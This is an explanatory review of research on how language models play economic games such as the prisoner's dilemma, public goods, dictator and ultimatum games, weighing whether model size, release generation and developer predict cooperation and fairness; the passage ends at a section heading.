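# Model scale and prosocial behavior of language models in economic games

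## What are the games, and how does a language model come to play them?

Economic games are small, exactly specified decision problems in which each player's earnings depend on the other players' choices and their own. Economists have long used them to measure how much people will cooperate, share or punish when doing so costs them money. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Since about 2023, researchers have had these models play the same games by putting the rules in the prompt. Some models cooperate in most rounds and others in almost none. Researchers want to know whether this difference correlates with a model's size, release date or training, and what causes it.

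### Two social dilemmas

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, without communicating, whether to cooperate or to defect, which means taking the action that pays the player more at the other's expense. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests for language models in games of this kind, use these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
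|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns 1 more in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. If both players defect for this reason, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

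Many other numbers produce the same dilemma. Let T be the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and S the lone cooperator's payoff. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, require that T > R > P > S, which makes defection dominant, and that 2R > T + S, which gives mutual cooperation the largest total payoff. In the table, T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a study of 25 models in 38 games, illustrates the dilemma with 5, 3, 1 and 0. With those numbers, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points instead of 1, and mutual cooperation yields three times as much as mutual defection instead of twice as much. A cooperation rate is the share of decisions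 in which a player takes the action that helps the others but lowers its own payoff, and it is always measured under a particular set of payoffs.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of N players starts with an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m, larger than 1 but smaller than N, and divides the result equally among all the players, whether they contributed or not:

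payoff = endowment − own contribution + m × total contributions / N

Take four players, a factor of 2 and an endowment of 100.

- If all four contribute everything, the pot of 400 doubles to 800 and each player gets 200.
- If all four keep everything, each has 100.
- If three contribute everything and one defects, the pot of 300 doubles to 600. Everyone draws 150, and the defector, who also kept 100, finishes with 250.
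- If one player contributes alone, the pot of 100 doubles to 200. Everyone draws 50, which is all the contributor has left, while the other three finish with 150.

Each unit that a player contributes returns m/N to that player, here half a unit, whatever the others do. Economists call this fraction the marginal per capita return. When it is below 1, the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, as Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a study of language models in a public goods game with rewards and punishments. The group still gains from every contribution because m is larger than 1. Since players choose an amount rather than yes or no, researchers usually report the share of the endowment that players contribute.

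### Two ways of dividing money

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about money keeps it all.

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a portion of a sum of money to a second player, the responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this offers as little as possible.

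The two games are most useful together. In the ultimatum game, a proposer may offer 40% out of generosity or out of fear that the responder will reject a smaller offer. The recipient in the dictator game can't refuse, so a player who offers 40% in the ultimatum game but gives nothing in the dictator game is being prudent rather than kind. A responder who rejects a low offer gives up money to keep the proposer from getting the larger share. One common explanation is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes.

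### How people play

People depart a long way from the self-interested calculation, and studies of language models usually set their results against human averages.

Affonso gives a human cooperation rate of about 37% for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which the players play only once. Affonso attributes the figure to Mengel (2018), *Risk and Temptation*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) covering 96 studies and more than 3,500 participants. The figure is less certain than it looks, because 0.370 is the constant term in Mengel's regression of cooperation rates on payoffs, which Gächter and colleagues reproduce. The constant is the predicted rate when the indices of risk, temptation and efficiency are all zero, and no true prisoner's dilemma has such payoffs. For the payoffs in the table above, the same equation gives about 26%. The plain average across the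 studies may still be near 37%, but the regression does not establish that.

In their own experiments, Gächter and colleagues used eight versions of the game with different payoffs. University students cooperated in 28% to 49% of cases, depending on the version, and workers recruited online in 40% to 60%. In a further experiment, about 1,600 online workers each played a single game, and between 47% and 64% cooperated. The most consistent influence was how much more players gained from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. People cooperated more when this difference was larger. A model that cooperates half the time could therefore count as more or less cooperative than people, depending on the payoffs and on which people it is compared with.

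In public goods games, the usual benchmark is an average contribution of 37.7% of the endowment. Affonso takes it from Zelmer (2003), *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, a meta-analysis of 27 studies with 711 groups. Zelmer found that people contribute more when the marginal per capita return is higher, when they can talk to each other and when the group stays together, and less when they have played before. Contributions also typically start fairly high and fall over the rounds, which the average doesn't show.

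The ultimatum benchmark is the most reliable of the three. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40% of the money on average and responders reject 16% of offers. Dictators give a little over a quarter on average, and about a third of them give nothing.

"Human" here means the people economists have tested. Henrich (2000) reported ultimatum game results from the Machiguenga, an indigenous people of the Peruvian Amazon, and argued that if others could replicate the results, economists would have to reconsider the assumption that all humans make economic decisions the same way.

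### From game to prompt

Games like these are easy to put into plain language, as *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) points out, and this is much of their appeal. Affonso builds each prompt from three parts: the rules, the history of play so far and a request for a choice. In one example, the rules state that the model and another player will each choose Option J or Option F for ten rounds, and list the payoffs for every combination. The history shows that both players chose J for four rounds, then the other player switched to F for two rounds while the model stayed with J. The request is for a choice in round seven. J is the cooperative option, though the prompt doesn't label it that way, so a model that answers J is cooperating with a player who has just defected twice.

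The options have neutral letters as labels because words like "cooperate" and "defect" would make one answer sound nicer. A model may also favor a particular letter or whichever option comes first, so Affonso draws the letters at random from six pairs and shuffles the order of the options. Gächter and colleagues took a similar precaution with people, who saw only options A and B, with the cooperative option sometimes labeled A and sometimes B.

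A game can be one-shot, with no history, or repeated over many rounds. In repeated play, the software running the experiment adds each round's choices to the next prompt so that the model can see them. The other player may be a copy of the same model (self-play), a different model (cross-play) or a fixed rule. The best-known rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Repetition changes the incentives because even a selfish player can earn more by cooperating when the game is likely enough to continue.

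The same prompt can produce different answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1.0, the value used in Affonso, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most likely word. Researchers therefore send the same prompt many times and count the answers. If a model picks the cooperative letter in 60 of 100 separate samples, its cooperation rate is 60%, plus or minus roughly ten percentage points. Ten rounds of one repeated game give less information than ten separate samples, because a single early defection can change all the later rounds.

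A cooperation rate from repeated play also depends heavily on the opponent. A model that plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds cooperates 100% of the time with an opponent that always cooperates, but only in the first round, or 10% of the time, with one that always defects. Researchers therefore also report reciprocation, the probability of cooperating after the other player has just cooperated, and forgiveness, the probability of cooperating after the other player has just defected. Both reveal more about how a model responds to others than the overall rate does.

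In Affonso, sixteen mostly cheap models played each other as well as fixed rules, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. Nine frontier models, the most capable that their developers offered, played only against fixed rules, with one trial per combination. Part of any gap between the cheap and frontier models may therefore come from their different opponents, and each frontier figure is less certain. Most of the games also ran for ten rounds, so their results are not directly comparable with the human benchmark of 37%, which comes from one-shot play.

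### What the model is playing for

People in economic experiments usually play for money. The students in the study by Gächter and colleagues took home £4.79 on average, and a randomly chosen game determined the amount. A model gets only points, which are words in a prompt, and nothing happens to it if it collects 0 instead of 5. The textbook prediction that a self-interested player will defect is little help in predicting what a model will do until the prompt or its training gives it an interest to pursue.

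Researchers differ in whether they give the model a goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models the rules and the history and asked for a decision with a justification, but deliberately left out any goal. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to pursue selfish goals, and every model they tested, large or small, always defected in one-shot dilemmas. A model that defects under such an instruction is partly obeying it, whereas defection without a stated goal shows what the model treats as the point of the game. Pooling the two kinds of result as if they measured the same trait will produce trends that come from the prompts.

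### Size, generation and training

Model size is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Many developers do not publish it, so researchers use price tier, budget or frontier, instead. Price tier tracks size only roughly because developers also set prices for commercial reasons. Anthropic's Haiku models belong to the budget tier and its Sonnet and Opus models to the frontier tier, while OpenAI sold GPT-4.1 alongside cheaper versions called Mini and Nano. A generation is one of a developer's successive releases, such as GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. Size, training text and training method can all change in a new generation, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a change in behavior between generations.

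Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At each step, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions. Researchers can still make it play a game by writing the game as a passage that stops just before the choice, then comparing the probabilities the model assigns to J and F as the next word.

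All later training is post-training, and it usually has several parts:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the prediction exercise on a much smaller set of written examples of good answers. This is what first turns a base model into something like an assistant.
- Preference training moves the model toward answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict people's ratings and then adjust the language model toward answers with high predicted ratings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Anthropic's variant, constitutional AI, uses a model to do part of the judging according to a written list of principles.
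- Reasoning training produces reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers typically reward attempts that reach a correct result, often on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check.

None of this training has to include economic games. Affonso suggests that the cooperative tendencies of current models are largely a by-product of training choices that developers made for other reasons.

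### Three explanations

One explanation of the differences is that more capable models understand the games better. A capable model works out that defection dominates in a one-shot dilemma, offers little to a responder who will accept anything, and cooperates when future rounds make cooperation profitable. If this explanation is right, play should correlate with scores on capability tests and follow the incentives when researchers change the payoffs. Equally capable models should also play alike, regardless of who trained them. However, the explanation assumes that the model is trying to maximize its own payoff. A model trying to maximize the group's total would contribute its whole endowment to the public good and would be just as competent as one that contributed nothing. The explanation therefore makes its clearest predictions when the prompt states the model's goal.

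Another explanation is imitation. The training text is full of people sharing, bargaining, trusting and holding grudges, and a program that predicts such text may reproduce the behavior in it. If so, base models should resemble people in these games before any post-training, and the resemblance should grow with size, because larger models predict text better. But the same text includes game theory textbooks, in which the right answer to the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. A model that continues a prompt in the style of a textbook will look like a capable strategist. Affonso credits the mathematical and logical content of the training text for the models' similar skill at competitive games, and suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in that text. Both suggestions mix imitation with capability, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

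The remaining possible explanation is post-training. Developers reward some kinds of answers over others, and the effects may carry over to games the developers never had in mind. If so, equally capable models should play differently depending on their developer and post-training method, and a model's play should change after a new stage of post-training even though its size stays the same.

We cannot decide among these explanations by comparing two named products. Across the ten cooperation games in Affonso, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of decisions and GPT-5 Nano in 1.5%. Opus, the more capable model, may have seen the value of keeping a partner over ten rounds. It may be larger and have absorbed more of the cooperative norms in human writing, or Anthropic's post-training may favor fairness in a way that OpenAI's does not. The two models differ in developer, price tier, training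 text and post-training, and in this study they also faced different sets of opponents.

Comparing more products is of limited help in isolating the effect of post-training. Affonso finds that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. Affonso interprets this as evidence that training influences cooperation, but acknowledges that observational data cannot identify the mechanism. Developers choose the training text and network design as well as the post-training, so any of these could produce a strong developer effect.

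To separate these explanations, researchers need comparisons that change one thing at a time. They can compare a base model before and after a particular stage of training, several sizes of one model family trained the same way, or one model with its written reasoning switched on and off. Outside researchers can make the first comparison if the developer has published the base model's parameters, but for most commercial products the developer never does.

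## Do larger models cooperate more than smaller ones, and newer ones more than older ones?

In most model families that researchers have tested, larger models cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma than smaller ones. The effect is smaller than the best-known figures suggest, and in public goods games it sometimes reverses. Newer models don't consistently cooperate more than older ones. Cooperation has risen from release to release in Google's cheap Flash models, fallen in OpenAI's Mini models and barely changed in Anthropic's frontier models.

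### An early result from GPT-3

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) tested models with short stories instead of payoff tables. In one, Microsoft and Apple each decide whether to share their patents with the other. The stories covered the prisoner's dilemma, the dictator game, a version of the ultimatum game, and a punishment game in which someone decides how harshly to treat a person who broke an agreement. The model chose from a short list of actions, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each. It had no opponent and no score, and the basic prompt gave it no goal. The results show which action a model favors in a story, but it may act differently over ten rounds against a player who defects.

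Chan and colleagues tested base versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 models and "instruct" versions, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Larger instruct models were more likely to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, split money equally in the dictator game, reject stingy offers in the ultimatum game, and choose a punishment in proportion to the harm. The base models' behavior changed little with size, and neither did that of UnifiedQA, a family of question-answering models. The researchers took this as a sign that instruction training plays a crucial role in the trend. Their comparison also doesn't fully separate size from age, because the largest instruct models were successive versions of one model, text-davinci.

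Incentives do not seem to explain the cooperation. The researchers told the models in some runs that the two parties would meet only once, and in others that they would meet forever. This difference should matter a great deal to a self-interested player, but it had no significant effect on any model in any game. When told to answer as a game theorist, the largest model cooperated much less, and the drop was bigger in the later versions of text-davinci. The model could evidently give the textbook answer when asked, but it cooperated by default.

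In a separate test, text-davinci-003 advised one of the parties in 36 conversations. It first recommended cooperating in 29 of them, and it usually appealed to generosity, goodwill or reputation. When the researchers argued against its advice, it changed its recommendation in only 12 of the 36.

The study's weak point is the quality of its prisoner's dilemmas. Of the 182 in the final dataset, text-davinci-002 wrote 136, and hired workers checked them. The researchers rechecked a sample of 20 and disagreed with the workers' verdict on 85% of them, most often over whether the explanation of the parties' incentives made sense. If a story gives nobody a reason to defect, choosing the friendly option requires no sacrifice and isn't cooperation in the sense used here. The trend with size may therefore partly reflect a growing tendency to pick the nicer-sounding answer.

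### Twenty-five models in ten cooperation games

Affonso avoided this problem by stating the payoffs and labeling the options neutrally. The 25 models came from seven developers. Ten of the 38 games count toward the cooperation rate: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games with different returns, and three other group games. One of these is the diner's dilemma, in which friends split a restaurant bill equally and each can order a cheap or an expensive dish. The prompts had no system message, and the example prompt that Affonso prints doesn't give the model a goal.

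Two of the four prisoner's dilemmas break the usual rule that mutual cooperation should give a larger total than any other outcome. In the "harsh" version, a lone defector earns 7, a lone cooperator earns 0 and mutual cooperation earns each player 3. Two players who take turns defecting therefore average 3.5 points each per round, more than they would earn by always cooperating. A pair that found this best joint strategy would score only 50% for cooperation. In the "medium" version, a lone defector earns 6, so taking turns earns as much as always cooperating.

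The table gives each model's average over the ten games.

| Developer | Cheaper models, which played each other and fixed rules | Frontier models, which played only fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 39.8%; Haiku 4.5 Thinking: 39.3% | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
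| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; 2.5 Flash Thinking: 26.5%; 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 31.0%; R1: 36.6% | |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4% | |
| Mistral | Ministral 14B: 37.5% | |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9% | |

The models differed far less in games that test skill. In coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices, all 25 scored between 0.62 and 0.85. Affonso also found similar scores for coordination, competition and strategic depth across price tiers, so the cheap models that rarely cooperate are not simply failing to understand the rules.

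### How much of the tier gap is due to size?

Anthropic's models show the clearest gap between tiers. The two Haiku models cooperated in 39% to 40% of decisions, and the four Sonnet and Opus models in 69% to 72%. In OpenAI's GPT-5 series, the cooperation rates were 1.5% for Nano, 6.3% for Mini and 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Affonso considers both patterns consistent with larger models cooperating more.

But the tiers also faced different opponents. Frontier models cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, so Affonso ran them only against fixed rules, several of which, such as tit-for-tat, reward cooperation. Haiku often played against other cheap models, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which defect almost regardless of what the other player does. A model that always copied its opponent would cooperate much less in Haiku's position than in a frontier model's.

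The published data allow an estimate of how much the other player's behavior contributes to the gap between Opus 4.6 and Haiku. From the second round on, Opus's opponent had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Haiku's 50% of the time. Opus cooperated 93% of the time after the other player cooperated and Haiku 69%, while both cooperated about 5% of the time after a defection. Weighting these probabilities by how often each situation arose gives overall cooperation rates of about 68% for Opus and 37% for Haiku, a gap of 32 points. If Opus had faced cooperation only as often as Haiku did, the same probabilities would give it a rate of about 49%, and the gap would shrink to 12 points. If Haiku had faced cooperation as often as Opus did, its rate would be 51%, and the gap would be 17 points.

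By this estimate, roughly half of the gap comes from how the opponents played. This probably overstates the opponents' effect, because some opponents, using rules such as tit-for-tat, cooperated more in response to Opus's own cooperation. The mix of games may also have differed. The study lists 13 fixed rules for the prisoner's dilemma and only three that apply to every game, so prisoner's dilemmas probably made up a larger share of the frontier models' trials.

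Another experiment with Anthropic's models supports the smaller estimate. In *M-CARE*, a collection of case reports on unusual model behavior, Jeong (2026) had pairs of models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma without any goal in the prompt. Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 95% of decisions when playing itself, and Sonnet in 100%. When Haiku played Sonnet, both always cooperated. Haiku 4.5 thus cooperated at more than twice the rate that Affonso recorded, and the gap between it and Sonnet was about five points instead of about thirty. However, there was little room for a larger gap with both models so close to 100%.

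Opponents' behavior can't cause differences in first-round play, since they haven't done anything yet. All four frontier Anthropic models cooperated in the first round of every game. GPT-4.1 did so in 90% of games, Gemini 3 Pro in 87%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 63%, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 13% and GPT-5 Nano in 2%. Affonso's table of first-round play doesn't include Haiku or GPT-5 Mini, the models for which it would be most useful.

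The best evidence on size in this study comes from comparing OpenAI's Nano and Mini models within the same generation. Both are in the cheaper group, so they faced opponents from the same pool. GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated 15.1% of the time and GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%. In the next generation, the rates were 1.5% for Nano and 6.3% for Mini. Both gaps are well outside the statistical error, and the opponents and prompts don't explain them. However, OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes and may have trained Nano and Mini differently.

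Google's models do not fit this pattern. Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper model, cooperated in 56.8% of decisions and Gemini 3 Pro in 56.2%, even though Pro's opponents were more cooperative. Among the models whose names include their size, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated about half as often under the same design as Ministral 14B, which has a fifth as many parameters. Those two models come from different developers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

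### Newer releases

Cooperation fell about eightfold across three generations of OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. All three faced opponents from the same pool. Affonso describes a 33-fold decline across four generations, from 50.3% to 1.5%, in a series that runs from GPT-4o Mini through GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 Nano. That series covers only three generations and twice moves to a smaller size, so part of its decline is the size effect just described.

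The paper also warns that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. This is wrong because the 33-fold figure is for GPT-5 Nano and measures the fall in cooperation, not the rise in defection. Defection rose from about 50% of decisions with GPT-4o Mini to about 94% with GPT-5 Mini, which is a large increase but less than double.

Among OpenAI's full-size models, cooperation fell from 53.7% of decisions with GPT-4.1 to 23.0% with GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% with GPT-5.4. All three played only against fixed rules. The estimates are rough because each combination was run only once, with 95% confidence intervals of 45% to 62% for GPT-4.1 and 40% to 57% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3 clearly cooperated less than the other two, whose rates are too close to separate.

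Cooperation instead rose over three generations of Google's Flash models, from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8%. This comparison is about as well controlled as the Mini one, since the product line and opponent pool stayed the same. Affonso cites Gemini 3 Pro's 56.2% as confirmation that the rise extends beyond Flash, but the study includes no earlier Pro model for comparison. The only measured change in the Pro line is a drop of about 20 percentage points, as the later Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in 35.7% of decisions.

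Anthropic's Sonnet rose from 69.0% to 70.9% between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus rose from 70.4% to 71.5%. Both changes are far smaller than the margin of error. But version numbers don't measure how much a developer changed a model, and two releases close together may have had similar training.

Cooperation rates did not move in the same direction across successive releases from all three developers, even though all three developers' models became more capable over this period. This suggests that cooperation does not depend mainly on general capability. The newest models in the study are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each developer has since released a newer one. Because rates changed abruptly between earlier releases, the current models may behave differently.

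### Does the developer matter more than size?

Affonso claims that the developer explains the most variation in cooperation, but the supplementary table cited for this lists only an average and a range for each developer, not the share of variance that the developer or any other factor explains. Some of the averages are also hard to reconcile with the rates for individual models. For example, the table gives Anthropic an average of 55.2%, but the mean of its six models is about 60%.

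As a rough check, differences between the developers' averages account for about 40% of the variance in the 25 models' rates, meaning their spread around the overall mean of 39%. Dividing the models into cheaper and frontier tiers accounts for about 36%. The developer's small lead is partly automatic, because seven averages can fit 25 rates more closely than two can. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have only one model each, so their averages match their models' rates exactly. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, tier accounts for about 39% of the variance and developer for about 36%.

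The study's data do not support calling the developer the dominant influence. First-round rates differ widely between developers, but they differ nearly as much between models from a single developer. OpenAI's range from 1.5% to 53.7%. This does not establish that size matters more than the developer, because a model's tier also determines its opponents.

The number of trials is also unclear. The description of the two designs gives 54,560 trials for the cheaper models and about 3,300 for the frontier models, which is about 6,000 more than the stated total of 51,906. The counts for individual models add up to the stated total, with 47,969 for the cheaper group and 3,937 for the frontier group, so the larger total was probably the number planned. Within the cheaper group, the counts range from 1,529 trials for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the design called for every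 model to meet every other equally often. Unless each game was counted for only one of its two players, even the cheaper models did not all face the same mix of opponents.

### Open-weight models of known size

Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the parameters. Researchers know how large these models are and can afford to run thousands of games with them.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In the standard setting, ten players in two groups of five played each of six games for five rounds, with 50 repetitions per model. The standard prompt explained the rules and payoffs without telling the players what to aim for. The study scored each model's play from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome expected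 from self-interested play.

A tenfold increase in size moved play 0.058 closer to the group's best outcome, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.099. Kumar and colleagues call size the dominant predictor among the model characteristics they examined, but the effect is small. The more than hundredfold increase from the smallest model to the largest corresponds to a shift of only about 0.12 on a scale of 1. A model family one standard deviation more cooperative than average played 0.084 closer to the group's best outcome, which by the same estimate equals the effect of a 28-fold increase in size. Google's Gemma 4 and the OLMo models came closest to that outcome, and Granite 4 and Nemotron were furthest from it.

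The researchers also included each model's score on a mathematics test in the analysis. The effect of size remained, and the mathematics score had no clear effect of its own. Mathematical skill is therefore a poor measure of whatever moves larger models toward the group optimum.

Whether the effect of size reflects cooperation is less certain. Models did best in a game called Weakest-Link, coming close to the group optimum in 64% of games, compared with 2.4% of public goods games and 0.5% of games about sharing a common resource. In Weakest-Link, each player chooses an effort level, and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. A player who expects the others to choose the maximum earns most by choosing it too, so high effort requires confidence in the others but no sacrifice. The estimate for size averages over all six games, so larger models might be better at coordinating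 but no more willing to give up some of their own payoff for others.

*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes the broadest claim about the prisoner's dilemma. It reports on more than 100 models that played each other repeatedly, in about 10,000 games. Within a series, the smaller models tended to defect more, and the larger ones consistently lost this tendency. With 100 models there are 4,950 possible pairs, so each pair met about twice. Because every model faced roughly the same opponents, the comparison avoids the problem of unequal opponents in Affonso. However, the post gives no cooperation rates by size, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its magnitude. It also reports that one model, GLM-4.5, often secured draws through persuasion, which suggests that the players could talk to each other. Results from a game with conversation may not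 carry over to one without it.

Jeong also ran three small open-weight models against copies of themselves, for ten matches each. Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B cooperated in every round, as Sonnet did, while Llama 3.1 8B cooperated in 71.2% of decisions. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore match a frontier model, and two models of the same size can differ by almost 30 percentage points. Jeong concludes that cooperation does not simply scale with size.

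The conditions favored cooperation. After every round the match continued with a probability of 0.85, so the average match lasts a little under seven rounds. If the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, a player who always cooperates earns 3 points per round with Jeong's payoffs, or 20 on average over the match. One who defects from the start earns 5 points once and 1 point per round after that, or about 10.7 on average. Even a selfish player would therefore cooperate with such a partner, and in self-play a cooperative model always has a cooperative partner. When most models score near 100%, it is hard to measure the effect of size with a test like this.

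### The same family in two games

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) has the most informative size series, with seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model played copies of itself in ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and ten rounds of a four-player public goods game, in which each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every player. The standard prompt used a plain persona and neutral wording, and the Qwen3 models had their optional reasoning mode switched off. The rates for the two games are averages over 30 runs.

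| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation rate | Public goods: share contributed in round 1 | Public goods: share contributed in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7% | 50% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |

Whether larger Qwen3 models cooperate more depends on the game. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, never cooperated, while the three larger ones nearly always did. This agrees with the LessWrong tournament, although nearly all of the change occurs between 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the public goods game, played in groups of four, the order is reversed. The 4B model contributed everything it had, while the 32B model ended up contributing nothing, despite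 cooperating in 95% of its prisoner's dilemma decisions.

The public goods pattern does not hold in the older Qwen2.5 models, where the 14B version gave more than the 7B version. Newer generations do not consistently cooperate more either. Between Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 models of about the same size, the direction of change depended on the game. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 7% to 100%, while final contributions to the public good fell from 89% to 48%. In Qwen3 8B, both were 100%.

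Some of these results also depend on the order in which the actions are listed. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions, with the same wording and payoffs, Qwen3 14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points, to about 27%. That drop is larger than any gap among the three bigger Qwen3 models. Affonso shuffled the options, which should largely avoid this problem. In a size series with a fixed order, a jump from 0% to 100% could partly reflect differences in the models' bias toward the first or second option.

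Cooperation near 100% is also a doubtful sign of social skill, because a model that always cooperates can score high without responding to the other player. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares five open-weight models with people in two conditions. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed, as expected if they cared about being repaid. The Qwen model cooperated in every round of both conditions, and the Phi model cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

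Differences between set-ups can be larger than any size effect in these studies. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 19.9% of decisions in Affonso's ten games. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the same model, answering without written reasoning, cooperated in 100% of decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, however much of the game's history it could see. The two studies used different games, opponents and prompts, but the model's parameters were the same, so the 80-point difference cannot be an effect of model size. A comparison between a small model in one study and a large model in another could easily show a gap that large in either direction.

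## Do larger and newer models divide money more fairly?

Larger and newer models do not consistently share more. In the most detailed recent comparison, the newest OpenAI model offered more than its predecessors in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, but gave away less than GPT-4 in the dictator game, where the other player cannot. This looks more like better bargaining than greater fairness. Several other models did the reverse, sharing more when the other player could not refuse, which no ordinary preference for fairness explains.

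### The gap between offers and gifts

A recipient can reject an ultimatum offer but not a dictator gift, so offering a larger average share of the money in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game is a sign of strategic play. Among people, the average ultimatum offer exceeds the average dictator gift by somewhat under 15 percentage points. This gap would be zero for a player who cared strongly about equality and split evenly in both games. It would also be almost zero for a selfish player who expected the responder to accept anything, so interpreting the gap requires knowing how much the player gave in each game.

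The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, put inequity aversion into a formula. For two players it is:

utility = own payoff − α × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

The weight α measures envy, the dislike of having less than the other player, and β measures guilt, the dislike of having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt.

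Suppose a proposer offers a share s of the money, less than half, to a responder with an envy weight of 0.5. The proposer would keep 1 − s, so the responder would be behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − 0.5 × (1 − 2s), or 2s − 0.5. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, so it is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects any share below 25%. For example, an offer of 20% is worth −0.1 and one of 30% is worth +0.1. For an envy weight of α, the threshold is α / (1 + 2α), which approaches 50% as envy grows but never passes it.

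The formula also covers dictators. Giving away one more cent costs the dictator a cent but narrows the difference between the players by two cents, which is worth 2β cents to the dictator. A dictator therefore gives half if β, the guilt weight, is above 0.5, and nothing if it is lower. A player who gives half would also offer half in the ultimatum game, and one who gives nothing can't offer less, so in this theory a player's offer is never smaller than their gift.

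### Early models

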